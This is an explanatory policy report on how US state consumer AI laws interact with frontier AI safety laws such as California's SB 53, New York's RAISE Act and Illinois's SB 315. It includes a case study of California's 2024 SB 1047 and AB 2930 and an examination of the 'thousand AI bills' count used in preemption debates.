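# Do state consumer AI laws help or hinder the governance of advanced AI risk?

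## Two kinds of state AI law and the claims about how they interact

In the United States, most law written specifically for artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has passed no general AI statute, while at least 40 states had enacted AI laws by July 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). Consumer AI laws address harm that AI systems do now to the people they are used on, such as discrimination in hiring, lending or housing, or harm from unsafe chatbots. Frontier AI laws address catastrophic risk from the most capable models. The three frontier laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Whether consumer laws make frontier laws easier or harder to pass, defend and enforce is an open question. It matters in practice because the same legislatures consider both kinds of law and the same attorneys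 general enforce them.

### A rejected applicant and a large developer

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants and rejects a Colorado resident. From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require the company to have already posted a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must also give her a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it, plus a way to find out the product's name, its maker and the kinds of personal data it used. She can ask the company to correct wrong facts, but not a score or a prediction. She can also ask for the decision to be reconsidered by a trained person with authority to reverse it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act applies only if the software's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome. If the company ignores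 her, she cannot sue under the act, because only the state attorney general can enforce it.

The company in this example is the deployer, the party that uses a system on people. The firm that sold it the software is the developer, which must give the deployer documentation of the product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Colorado defines "developer" broadly enough to include a firm that only licenses out such a tool. The act exempts makers of general-purpose chatbots if they do not market the chatbot for decisions of this sort and they forbid that use in their terms.

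Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, it must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to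 the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 imposes no duties on a hospital or bank that uses the model, and it gives individuals no right to a notice or an appeal. The two statutes barely overlap in subject, so the argument about them is mostly about politics and institutions.

### The main laws

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, was replaced before it took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differences in how an automated system treats or affects a protected group. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives its original start date as February 1, 2026. Legislators postponed it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement weeks before the new date, according to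 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok models, could delay the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The frontier laws have advanced more smoothly. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed RAISE that December and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's text, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed with the same thresholds but added a major requirement, a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the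 first such mandate.

| Law | Kind | Signed | Whom it binds | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Consumer | May 17, 2024 | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Never; due February 1, then June 30, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier | September 29, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 |
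| New York RAISE Act | Frontier | December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumer | May 14, 2026 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | January 1, 2027, unless litigation delays it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier | July 6, 2026 | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

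### How federal law can displace these statutes

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts it into two types. In express preemption, Congress writes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating some matter. In implied preemption, a court infers the bar without such wording, either because federal regulation fills the whole field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state law conflicts with the federal one. The laws conflict when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication, so a federal AI bill that seems to spare a state law might still displace it.

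States can adopt stricter rules than Congress if federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If Congress enacted a 15-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one only if the federal deadline were a floor. Congress can also preserve particular categories of state law. It could, for example, preserve "generally applicable" law, such as a consumer fraud statute that covers AI without singling it out. Just Security points out that courts would have to interpret that phrase in this setting, and might not give it the meaning legislators intended.

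An executive order can do none of this. On December 11, 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

The executive order does not itself void any state law (Baker Botts, *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). Bullock explains in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) that only Congress can preempt state law by legislating, and that a federal agency can do so by regulation only where Congress has given it the authority. Bullock was writing about a leaked draft, but confirmed in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the signed version was the same in substance.

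The order could direct the Justice Department to sue states, but those suits need a basis in a federal statute or the Constitution. The order relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade. Since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court has mostly reserved the doctrine for laws that favor in-state businesses over out-of-state ones. An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), also covers laws whose burdens are "clearly excessive" relative to their local benefits. Bullock thinks the leading state AI laws would survive either test. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors preemption, concedes that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time" and wants Congress to act instead.

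### Five ways consumer laws might matter

Some critics oppose both kinds of law. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, singles out state safety rules for frontier models and state rules against algorithmic discrimination as "particularly problematic". It urges Congress to preempt state AI rules or, failing that, to impose a moratorium on new ones. Because the essay objects to both kinds of law, its objection to consumer laws is not evidence that they damage frontier laws. That narrower claim requires a mechanism, and there are five plausible ones.

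The most concrete claim about how the two kinds of law interact concerns enforcement capacity. Attorneys general enforce both, so lawyers and technical staff hired for cases about hiring software might later be better at reviewing a frontier framework. But consumer complaints might also take up their time. The statutes offer some support for the hopeful version, though it varies by state. Illinois developers must send incident reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and either office may pass them on. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administration, which reduces any competition for money. Frazier and Thierer regard growing state enforcement as a drawback in itself. Staffing records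 would settle much of this if they showed the same people moving from consumer cases to frontier ones, or frontier files waiting behind consumer ones.

Legal precedent from consumer laws could also help or hurt frontier laws. A ruling that upholds a consumer law might make frontier laws easier to defend, while a ruling that strikes one down might give challengers an argument to reuse. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the same constitutional argument against Colorado's SB 24-205, a California discrimination bill and RAISE. But it also argues that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave model development to Congress. On that view, a victory for a well-drafted consumer law would do little for RAISE. Evidence of either effect would be a ruling on the merits of a consumer law whose reasoning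 a later court applies to a frontier law. SB 24-205 never took effect, so it could not produce an enforcement ruling.

The claim about political capital is that legislators and governors have a limited appetite for AI regulation, which consumer laws might use up or an early success might increase. Bullock gives the best evidence that consumer laws use it up. Polis, a Democrat, crossed party lines to back broad preemption in order to get rid of Colorado's law, and that preemption would also have overridden other states' frontier laws. But Polis was already warning about a patchwork of state laws on the day he signed Colorado's, so the law may only have hardened his view. On the other side, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) portrays states as test beds where heavy bills failed and lighter ones passed. However, the learning it describes is from one frontier bill, California's vetoed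 SB 1047, to another, SB 53. Dated statements in which lawmakers cite a consumer law as their reason for supporting or rejecting a frontier bill would be better evidence than either.

The patchwork argument holds that differing state laws burden companies so much that Congress should displace them. If most of the differences come from consumer laws, those laws may lead Congress to displace frontier laws too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", and Frazier and Thierer base their case on the number of bills. The argument is weaker for the frontier laws alone, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, defends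 both kinds of law and wants a federal floor, because many regulators can cover more than one can.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress has preempted state technology laws to prevent fragmentation, but also to restrain outlier states and to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security. The last two motives would apply to frontier laws even if no consumer law existed, which is a difficulty for the claim that consumer laws hinder frontier governance by prompting preemption. The coverage of preemption bills helps test this claim, since a bill that preempted frontier laws but left consumer laws in place would be hard to blame on the consumer laws.

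The last mechanism is alliances. Groups that work on present harms may bring members and credibility to frontier bills, or they and frontier-safety groups may compete for attention and bargain away each other's priorities. The sponsors of SB 53 hint at cooperation. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists them as Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group, and Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign on AI safety. In Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* put frontier safety and child protection into a single bill. Perault and Ramaswamy's advice to police uses and leave development alone suggests competition instead, since it offers consumer advocates most of what they want while sacrificing frontier laws. Sponsor lists show who supported a bill, but not whether it needed their help. Better evidence would be votes that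 changed after a group joined, or a group that turned down a deal protecting only its own cause.

### The missing comparison

All five mechanisms are hard to test because nobody can observe which frontier laws would have passed without the consumer laws. Three states enacted frontier laws after Colorado passed its consumer law in 2024. From that sequence alone, we can't tell whether Colorado's law helped the frontier laws pass, made no difference, or kept states from passing more or stronger ones.

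Comparing states gives only limited evidence of whether consumer AI laws help or hinder frontier AI laws. A legislature that favors regulating technology will tend to pass both kinds, so a state can have both without either having caused the other. Colorado is not among the five states whose frontier bills CSIS compared. This might be because its consumer law, SB 24-205, used up legislators' willingness to regulate AI, or only because most frontier developers are elsewhere. The patchwork argument is also hard to test this way because it concerns how Congress responds to state laws. A federal ceiling would apply to every state, including those that never passed a consumer law, so there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

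The remaining evidence is the record of particular decisions, which consists of drafts, votes, and what people said at the time about why they changed course. Much of that testimony comes from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the startups whose compliance costs it describes, and a governor who regrets signing a law has reason to emphasize the trouble it caused. Their accounts are stronger evidence when they go against those interests, or when a vote or an amendment supports them.

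## California in 2024: a frontier safety bill and a discrimination bill in one session

California's 2024 session is a fairly direct test of whether consumer AI laws and frontier safety laws compete, because legislators considered one of each at the same time. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, on February 7. Eight days later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination. AB 2930 died on the last night of the session without a vote in the full Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Because neither bill became law, the session can show whether the bills got in each other's way, but not how an enforced consumer law affects frontier policy.

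### What each bill required

AB 2930 applied to software that makes decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar matters, or influences them enough to change the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) describes the June version, which would have required a large landlord, for example, to complete an impact assessment before first using such software to score rental applicants and every year afterward. The landlord could have skipped this if the software's developer had already done an assessment and the landlord used the product unmodified and as intended. If the landlord's assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the landlord could not have used the tool until someone had mitigated the risk. Applicants would have received a notice beforehand, an explanation afterward and a chance to correct wrong data. Public prosecutors could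 have sought $25,000 per violation in discrimination cases, after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem.

SB 1047 covered the training and release of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Before training, a developer needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk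 of such harm.

SB 1047 also included economic provisions, which help explain who supported it. It would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The June version also required frontier developers and large cloud providers to publish their prices and treat customers equally.

| Stage in 2024 | SB 1047 (frontier safety) | AB 2930 (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|
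| Introduced | February 7 | February 15 |
| First house, full vote | Senate, 32–1 | Assembly, 50–14 |
| Policy committees, second house | Assembly Privacy, June 18, 8–0; Assembly Judiciary, July 2, 9–1 | Senate Judiciary, hearing on July 2 |
| Major changes in August | Lighter duties, no new regulatory division | Employment only |
| Second house, full vote | Assembly passed it August 28 | None |
| End | Veto, September 29 | Inactive file, August 31 |

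### Backers and opponents

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. AB 2930 had no outside sponsor, and by July its registered supporters were mostly consumer, civil-rights and legal-aid groups, including Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute and TechEquity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists the supporters of SB 1047 in April. Most were AI safety organizations and startups, with an ironworkers' council among the few exceptions.

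Only Economic Security California Action is on both lists. Its case for SB 1047 was largely about market power. It told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and that the pricing rules would give smaller firms a fair chance. When the bill passed the Senate, Economic Security California Action (2024) put CalCompute at the top of its statement. The one formal alliance between the two camps therefore seems to have rested on what SB 1047 offered an economic-justice group, and there is no sign that it came from joint work on discrimination. Other groups may have backed SB 1047 after April, and this comparison would miss them.

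Some people outside the formal lists also wanted both bills. TechEquity lobbied for AB 2930, and its chief program officer, Samantha Gordon, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, met the legislators who wrote both bills and a third on labeling AI-generated content. He thought the three together would do most of what the EU's AI Act does.

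The two bills' opponents overlapped much more than their supporters did. The nine groups that registered against SB 1047 in April were all business associations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024) lists eight of them as opponents of AB 2930 that same month. The eight included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

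In April, a coalition of these associations warned that SB 1047 would add to "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". No state had a comprehensive AI discrimination law at the time, since Colorado's governor did not sign that state's until May 17. Industry's patchwork argument against this frontier bill therefore can't have depended on such laws.

SB 1047 also had its own opponents, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it would have regulated, as well as Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Many critics feared the bill would harm open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that developers could not guarantee in advance that nobody would misuse such a model, and that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

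AB 2930 drew broader opposition than the frontier safety bill because it would have regulated nearly every industry that makes automated decisions about people. Banks, insurers, hospitals, realtors, hotels and retailers all opposed it, and several asked for exemptions, arguing that other laws already covered them. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed the bill, including Blue Shield of California, Pfizer and the dating-app company Bumble.

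The technology companies were less united on AB 2930. Microsoft and the software firm Workday formally supported it in April, and Microsoft praised its "appropriate legal guardrails". Neither was on the July list of supporters, and KQED later named Microsoft among the companies lobbying against the bill. Among civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it as a one-size-fits-all answer to a problem that varies too much by context, and ACLU California Action was a registered opponent by July. The civil-rights side would have been divided over AB 2930 even without SB 1047.

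### How the bills changed

The first amendments to AB 2930 made concessions to both advocacy groups and businesses. Bauer-Kahan extended the bill from software that was a "controlling factor" in a decision to software that was a "substantial factor", as labor, privacy and civil-rights groups had requested. Google complained that a ban on "unjustified" differences in treatment would create a new kind of illegal discrimination, and she changed the word to "unlawful". She also exempted impact assessments from public-records requests, as businesses had demanded. By July, several groups that had sought amendments fully supported the bill.

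On August 15, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money, narrowed the bill to employment. The bill had covered ten areas, including education, housing, health care, financial services and criminal justice, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Consumer Watchdog reported at the time that the amended bill also left out state and local agencies and took enforcement away from the attorney general.

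The narrowed bill covered decisions that its own allies wanted left out. It applied to hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). But the California Nurses Association had asked legislators to exclude decisions made after hiring, and the broader coalition had made a similar request in April. Two state agencies were also already drafting rules on employment discrimination. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill and promised a stronger one the next year. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records the withdrawal as a move to the inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg. The move came about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned.

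Amendments strengthened SB 1047 in some ways and weakened it in others. In June, Bauer-Kahan's committee made it stricter. The committee removed an exemption that let developers avoid most duties by certifying that a model had no dangerous capabilities, and it made outside audits compulsory from 2028. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition, because staff thought the old wording might only require developers to try not to release them.

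Wiener made concessions in August, with the last two rounds of amendments dated August 19 and 22 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the amended bill dropped the new regulatory division and the criminal penalties for perjury. It asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of the stricter "reasonable assurance", and it limited what the attorney general could do before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had suggested some of the changes and then gave the bill measured support. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

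### The complaint that SB 1047 neglected discrimination

Alex Hanna is head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit created by former members of Google's ethical AI team. She told reporters that SB 1047 showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific forms of discrimination. She would rather have seen them consider standards for the technology that government contractors adopt and a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where its use had already led to racial discrimination. AB 2930 proposed neither, and because Hanna objected to the legislature's priorities as a whole, passing that bill would probably not have resolved her complaint.

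Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical risks, while misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses were demonstrable ones. She also thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, so a companion law on discrimination might not have persuaded her to support it.

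Some critics used the present-harm argument without wanting much regulation of either present or future harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told senators that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". It also opposed AB 2930, which addressed harms that had already happened. Committee staff cited, for example, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés to mark women down.

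In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Wiener answered, "You can't do everything in one bill," and pointed out that other bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes were moving through the legislature. That was true in July, when AB 2930, the main discrimination bill, had cleared the Assembly by a wide margin. His answer was much less persuasive by September. The legislature had passed bills on deepfakes and child safety, but AB 2930 was dead, and Gordon was complaining of "gaping holes" in the state's AI rules.

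The dispute took place mostly in the press. No civil-rights group was among the registered opponents of SB 1047 in April. One group that lobbied for AB 2930 also sponsored SB 1047, and another welcomed SB 1047's passage.

### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

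The second objection follows the logic of a consumer AI law. AB 2930 similarly applied to software that shaped a "consequential decision", whatever the size of the model. By that standard, a small program that rejects loan applicants deserves strict rules, while a huge general-purpose model may not if people mostly use it to draft emails. In this sense, Newsom did use an argument about present harms against a frontier bill.

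It is not well suited to the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can misuse a model that its developer released for ordinary purposes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who supported the bill, argued that open models could cause irreversible harm, which terms of service forbidding illegal activity would not remedy.

It is much less clear whether present-harm advocates influenced the veto. SB 1047's industry critics already favored regulating uses rather than models. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, for example, wanted rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography instead. The Consumer Technology Association had also used the language of "high risk" against the discrimination bill, AB 2930, objecting that it required assessments of every decision tool when it should cover only the riskiest uses.

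Newsom had other reasons for caution. In May, months before the bill reached him, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in the state's congressional delegation opposed the bill, and some of them asked him to veto it. After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier models, as the California Legislature notes. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, so he presumably did not object to size-based rules in principle.

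It is more plausible that other consumer bills hurt SB 1047 by giving Newsom political cover to reject it. Lawmakers had sent him many narrower AI bills on present harms, including election deepfakes and the labeling of AI-generated content, so he could reject SB 1047 without seeming to oppose AI regulation altogether. AB 2930 would have had no part in this. But establishing that the cover mattered would take testimony from Newsom or his staff.

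### Did the bills compete?

Bauer-Kahan's conduct is the best evidence that the two bills did not compete for votes. She chaired the committee that heard SB 1047 in June, which gave her a good opportunity to weaken or delay it if she saw it as a threat to AB 2930. Instead, her committee strengthened it. Its staff called the core safety requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records her vote in favor. She also helped add protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

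California's 2018 consumer privacy law made the frontier bill a little easier for Wiener to defend. He reminded an audience at Y Combinator that technology companies had predicted an exodus from the state if the privacy law passed, and that the exodus never came. That law was not about AI, and there is no evidence that the comparison changed anyone's vote.

The two bills did not compete much in committee. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* shows an Assembly committee voting on SB 1047 on July 2, the day Senate Judiciary was due to hear AB 2930, but the committees were in different houses. In August, SB 1047 went before Assembly Appropriations and AB 2930 went before Senate Appropriations. By the last night of the session, SB 1047 had cleared both houses. Legislative leaders could have traded one bill for the other in private, but neither bill's author suggested this in remarks to KQED, The Markup or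 Goldman, and the committee records contain no evidence of it. Those records also do not explain why Senate Appropriations cut AB 2930, so an account from its members would be more useful than anything now public.

Cost is one possible explanation for the cut. Staff had warned in April that the Civil Rights Department, which was to help enforce AB 2930, lacked the people and money to hold enforcement hearings. Another possible explanation is pressure from the industries that had asked for exemptions, since the cut gave many of them most of what they wanted.

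Lobbying is harder to assess. Only Economic Security California Action registered support for both bills, so supporters had little effort to divide. The same trade associations opposed both bills, which might have helped the bills by splitting their opponents' effort, or might have made little difference to organizations that routinely track hundreds of bills. California's lobbying reports could show which companies worked on which bill, but not how much effort each bill took, because employers of lobbyists do not have to break down their spending by bill.

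The two bills competed for press attention, and SB 1047 got much more of it. Kohler found that no other state AI measure had generated as much discussion as SB 1047, and Hanna complained about the "noise" around it. The lack of attention probably did not hurt AB 2930. Several AI bills with far less publicity passed that year, including one requiring AI companies to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content. Less publicity may even help a bill whose opponents are well organized.

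The previous year offers a rough comparison. In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Bauer-Kahan introduced a very similar bill, AB 331, which died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee amid broad industry opposition (Eric He, *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*, Politico, 2024). AB 2930 got further in 2024 alongside a frontier bill, but SB 1047 may not have helped it. Bauer-Kahan had by then dropped the right of individuals to sue and, for a time, won over Microsoft and Workday. Still, the discrimination bill ran into trouble at an appropriations committee in both years, so it probably would have failed in 2024 even without a competing frontier bill.

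## The claim that states have proposed a thousand AI laws

State legislators introduced 635 AI-related bills in 2024, including California's two, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, an online tracker run by a firm that follows legislation for clients. In 2025 they introduced more than 1,000 in little more than four months, and opponents of state regulation began citing the number as an argument for federal preemption. Whether consumer bills contributed to that argument depends partly on their share of the total.

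### Who used the number

Frazier and Thierer put the figure of a thousand in the title of their May 2025 essay and calculated that it meant almost eight new bills a day. Their total included some federal bills. In June, while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws, the journalism institute Poynter (2025) wrote that state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 bills "related to AI". A July briefing from the law firm Goodwin, *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), called them "AI regulatory bills". That is a much stronger claim, because many bills that mention AI don't regulate anyone.

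In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the figure as central to the fight in Congress. The politicians Frazier and Thierer quote talked more about the number of states than the number of bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, for example, warned of "50 different state regulations".

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was still using a bill count in March 2026, when he spoke of 1,200 bills introduced that year. That is almost exactly MultiState's total for all of 2025. By March 2026, MultiState had counted 1,561 bills in 45 states for 2026.

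### How the trackers count

MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly because it combines the interests of hundreds of clients. Its count includes bills that set up study committees, fund AI education or protect a "right to compute", along with bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. A bill that subsidizes AI companies therefore counts the same as a bill that fines them. MultiState is open about this and warns that fewer than 15% of state bills become law.

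The National Conference of State Legislatures also counted more than 1,000 bills in 2025. By March 20, 2026, it had counted just over 800 for that year in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). That is about half of MultiState's figure for the same month. Bills carried over from 2025, which 23 states allow, might explain part of the gap, because trackers can choose whether to count them.

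In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a project of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out bills that only touch on AI and still found 1,564 state bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They searched bill texts for terms such as "facial recognition" and "large language model", required enough matches to suggest that AI mattered to the bill, and dropped budget bills. The filter was loose, though, because a single mention of "artificial intelligence" was enough for a bill to qualify.

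Counts of how many bills became law vary even more. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, counted 73 laws by late October 2025. *Debunking The Deregulators*, a fact check for the Consumer Federation of America (Winters and Weiland, 2025), reports that a Vanderbilt University database had already reached 219 in August. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 for the year, its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

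| Count | What it includes | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI broadly defined, including budget items and self-driving cars | 1,208 | 144 or 145 |
| Vanderbilt database, from Winters and Weiland | AI bills of every kind in state records | 1,065 by August 11 | 219 |
| New York University, from Brennen | AI laws, with data center laws separate | No figure | 159 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills | Nearly 600 | 73 by late October |
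| IAPP tracker, from Winters and Weiland | Only bills that apply generally to private organizations | 56 by July | 6 |

States are proposing more AI bills but enacting fewer. MultiState counted 29% more AI bills in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier, and the number of states enacting any had fallen from 39 to 29. Anyone who judged the burden on companies by the number of bills would therefore have got the direction of change wrong. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have deterred some states from passing AI laws.

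### What the thousand bills contain

Adler estimated, from his own review of the bills and other people's analyses, that about 40% weren't really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. By those estimates, 600 of 1,000 bills would be about AI, and 60 of those would put specific requirements on developers. About 80% of state bills fail, so perhaps 12 of the 60 would become law. He would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals in a given year mattered for frontier AI development.

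These are rough estimates, and Adler's test is about developers. Many consumer laws instead put duties on deployers, such as clinics or insurers that use AI, so his count of 60 leaves out many laws that other businesses would notice.

Winters and Weiland point out that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. His estimate is useful because he is a critic of state AI laws. *What's up with the States?*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, described a "torrent" of state bills and also counted more than 1,000. Winters and Weiland add that state legislatures consider nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, so the AI bills make up about 0.4% of the total.

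University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) gives preliminary results from students there who sorted the bills by subject, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The largest theme was public-sector governance, with 223 bills, about half of them on government's own use of AI. The next four were consumer protection (113), transparency and labeling (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64). These four total 340 bills and roughly match what consumer AI laws cover. Frontier safety was not among the five largest themes.

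The five themes account for only 563 bills, so the mapping can't show how all the bills split between consumer bills and everything else. Pham and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the bills in their sample focused on setting up task forces.

### From 1,136 bills to one frontier law

Hayden reports that 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, and that 81% of those laws put no mandate on private AI companies, while the remaining 26 did. If those 26 were 19% of the laws, then about 137 laws passed and about 1,140 bills were introduced.

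That total matches the one in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a November tally of 1,136 bills and 136 laws. It lists 26 laws with private-sector mandates and 110 without. Hayden took the figures from there, so the memo does not independently confirm them. (MultiState gives the share of bills that became law as 10%, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12%.) The 26 laws with private-sector mandates amount to 2.3% of the bills. Most of the other 110 punish particular misuses of AI, especially deepfakes, or bind only government agencies.

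MultiState describes all 26, which makes it possible to sort them:

| Subject | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | 1 | California's SB 53 |
| Health care and health professions | 9 | Nebraska bars insurance reviewers from denying care solely on an algorithm's output |
| Chatbots | 5 | Maine requires disclosure when a chatbot might pass for a person |
| Rules for many industries | 4 | Texas bans the use of AI to encourage self-harm or crime |
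| Pricing software | 2 | New York bans software that helps landlords coordinate rental terms |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | California makes services liable for knowingly supporting deepfake pornography |
| Schools, utilities and food delivery | 3 | Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make final decisions on emergency shutoffs |

The other 25 address present harms, so they are consumer AI laws. One of them, California's AB 316, could still matter in a catastrophe because it stops a defendant, whether a frontier developer or a small software firm, from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

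None of the 25 is a broad discrimination law like Colorado's, which is the usual example of a burdensome state law. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) likewise describes a move from broad frameworks toward narrower disclosure rules.

New York's governor signed RAISE after MultiState made this tally. MultiState's year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, counts 28 laws with private-sector mandates out of 1,208 bills, and two of the 28 are frontier laws. The share of bills that became mandates on companies was still 2.3%.

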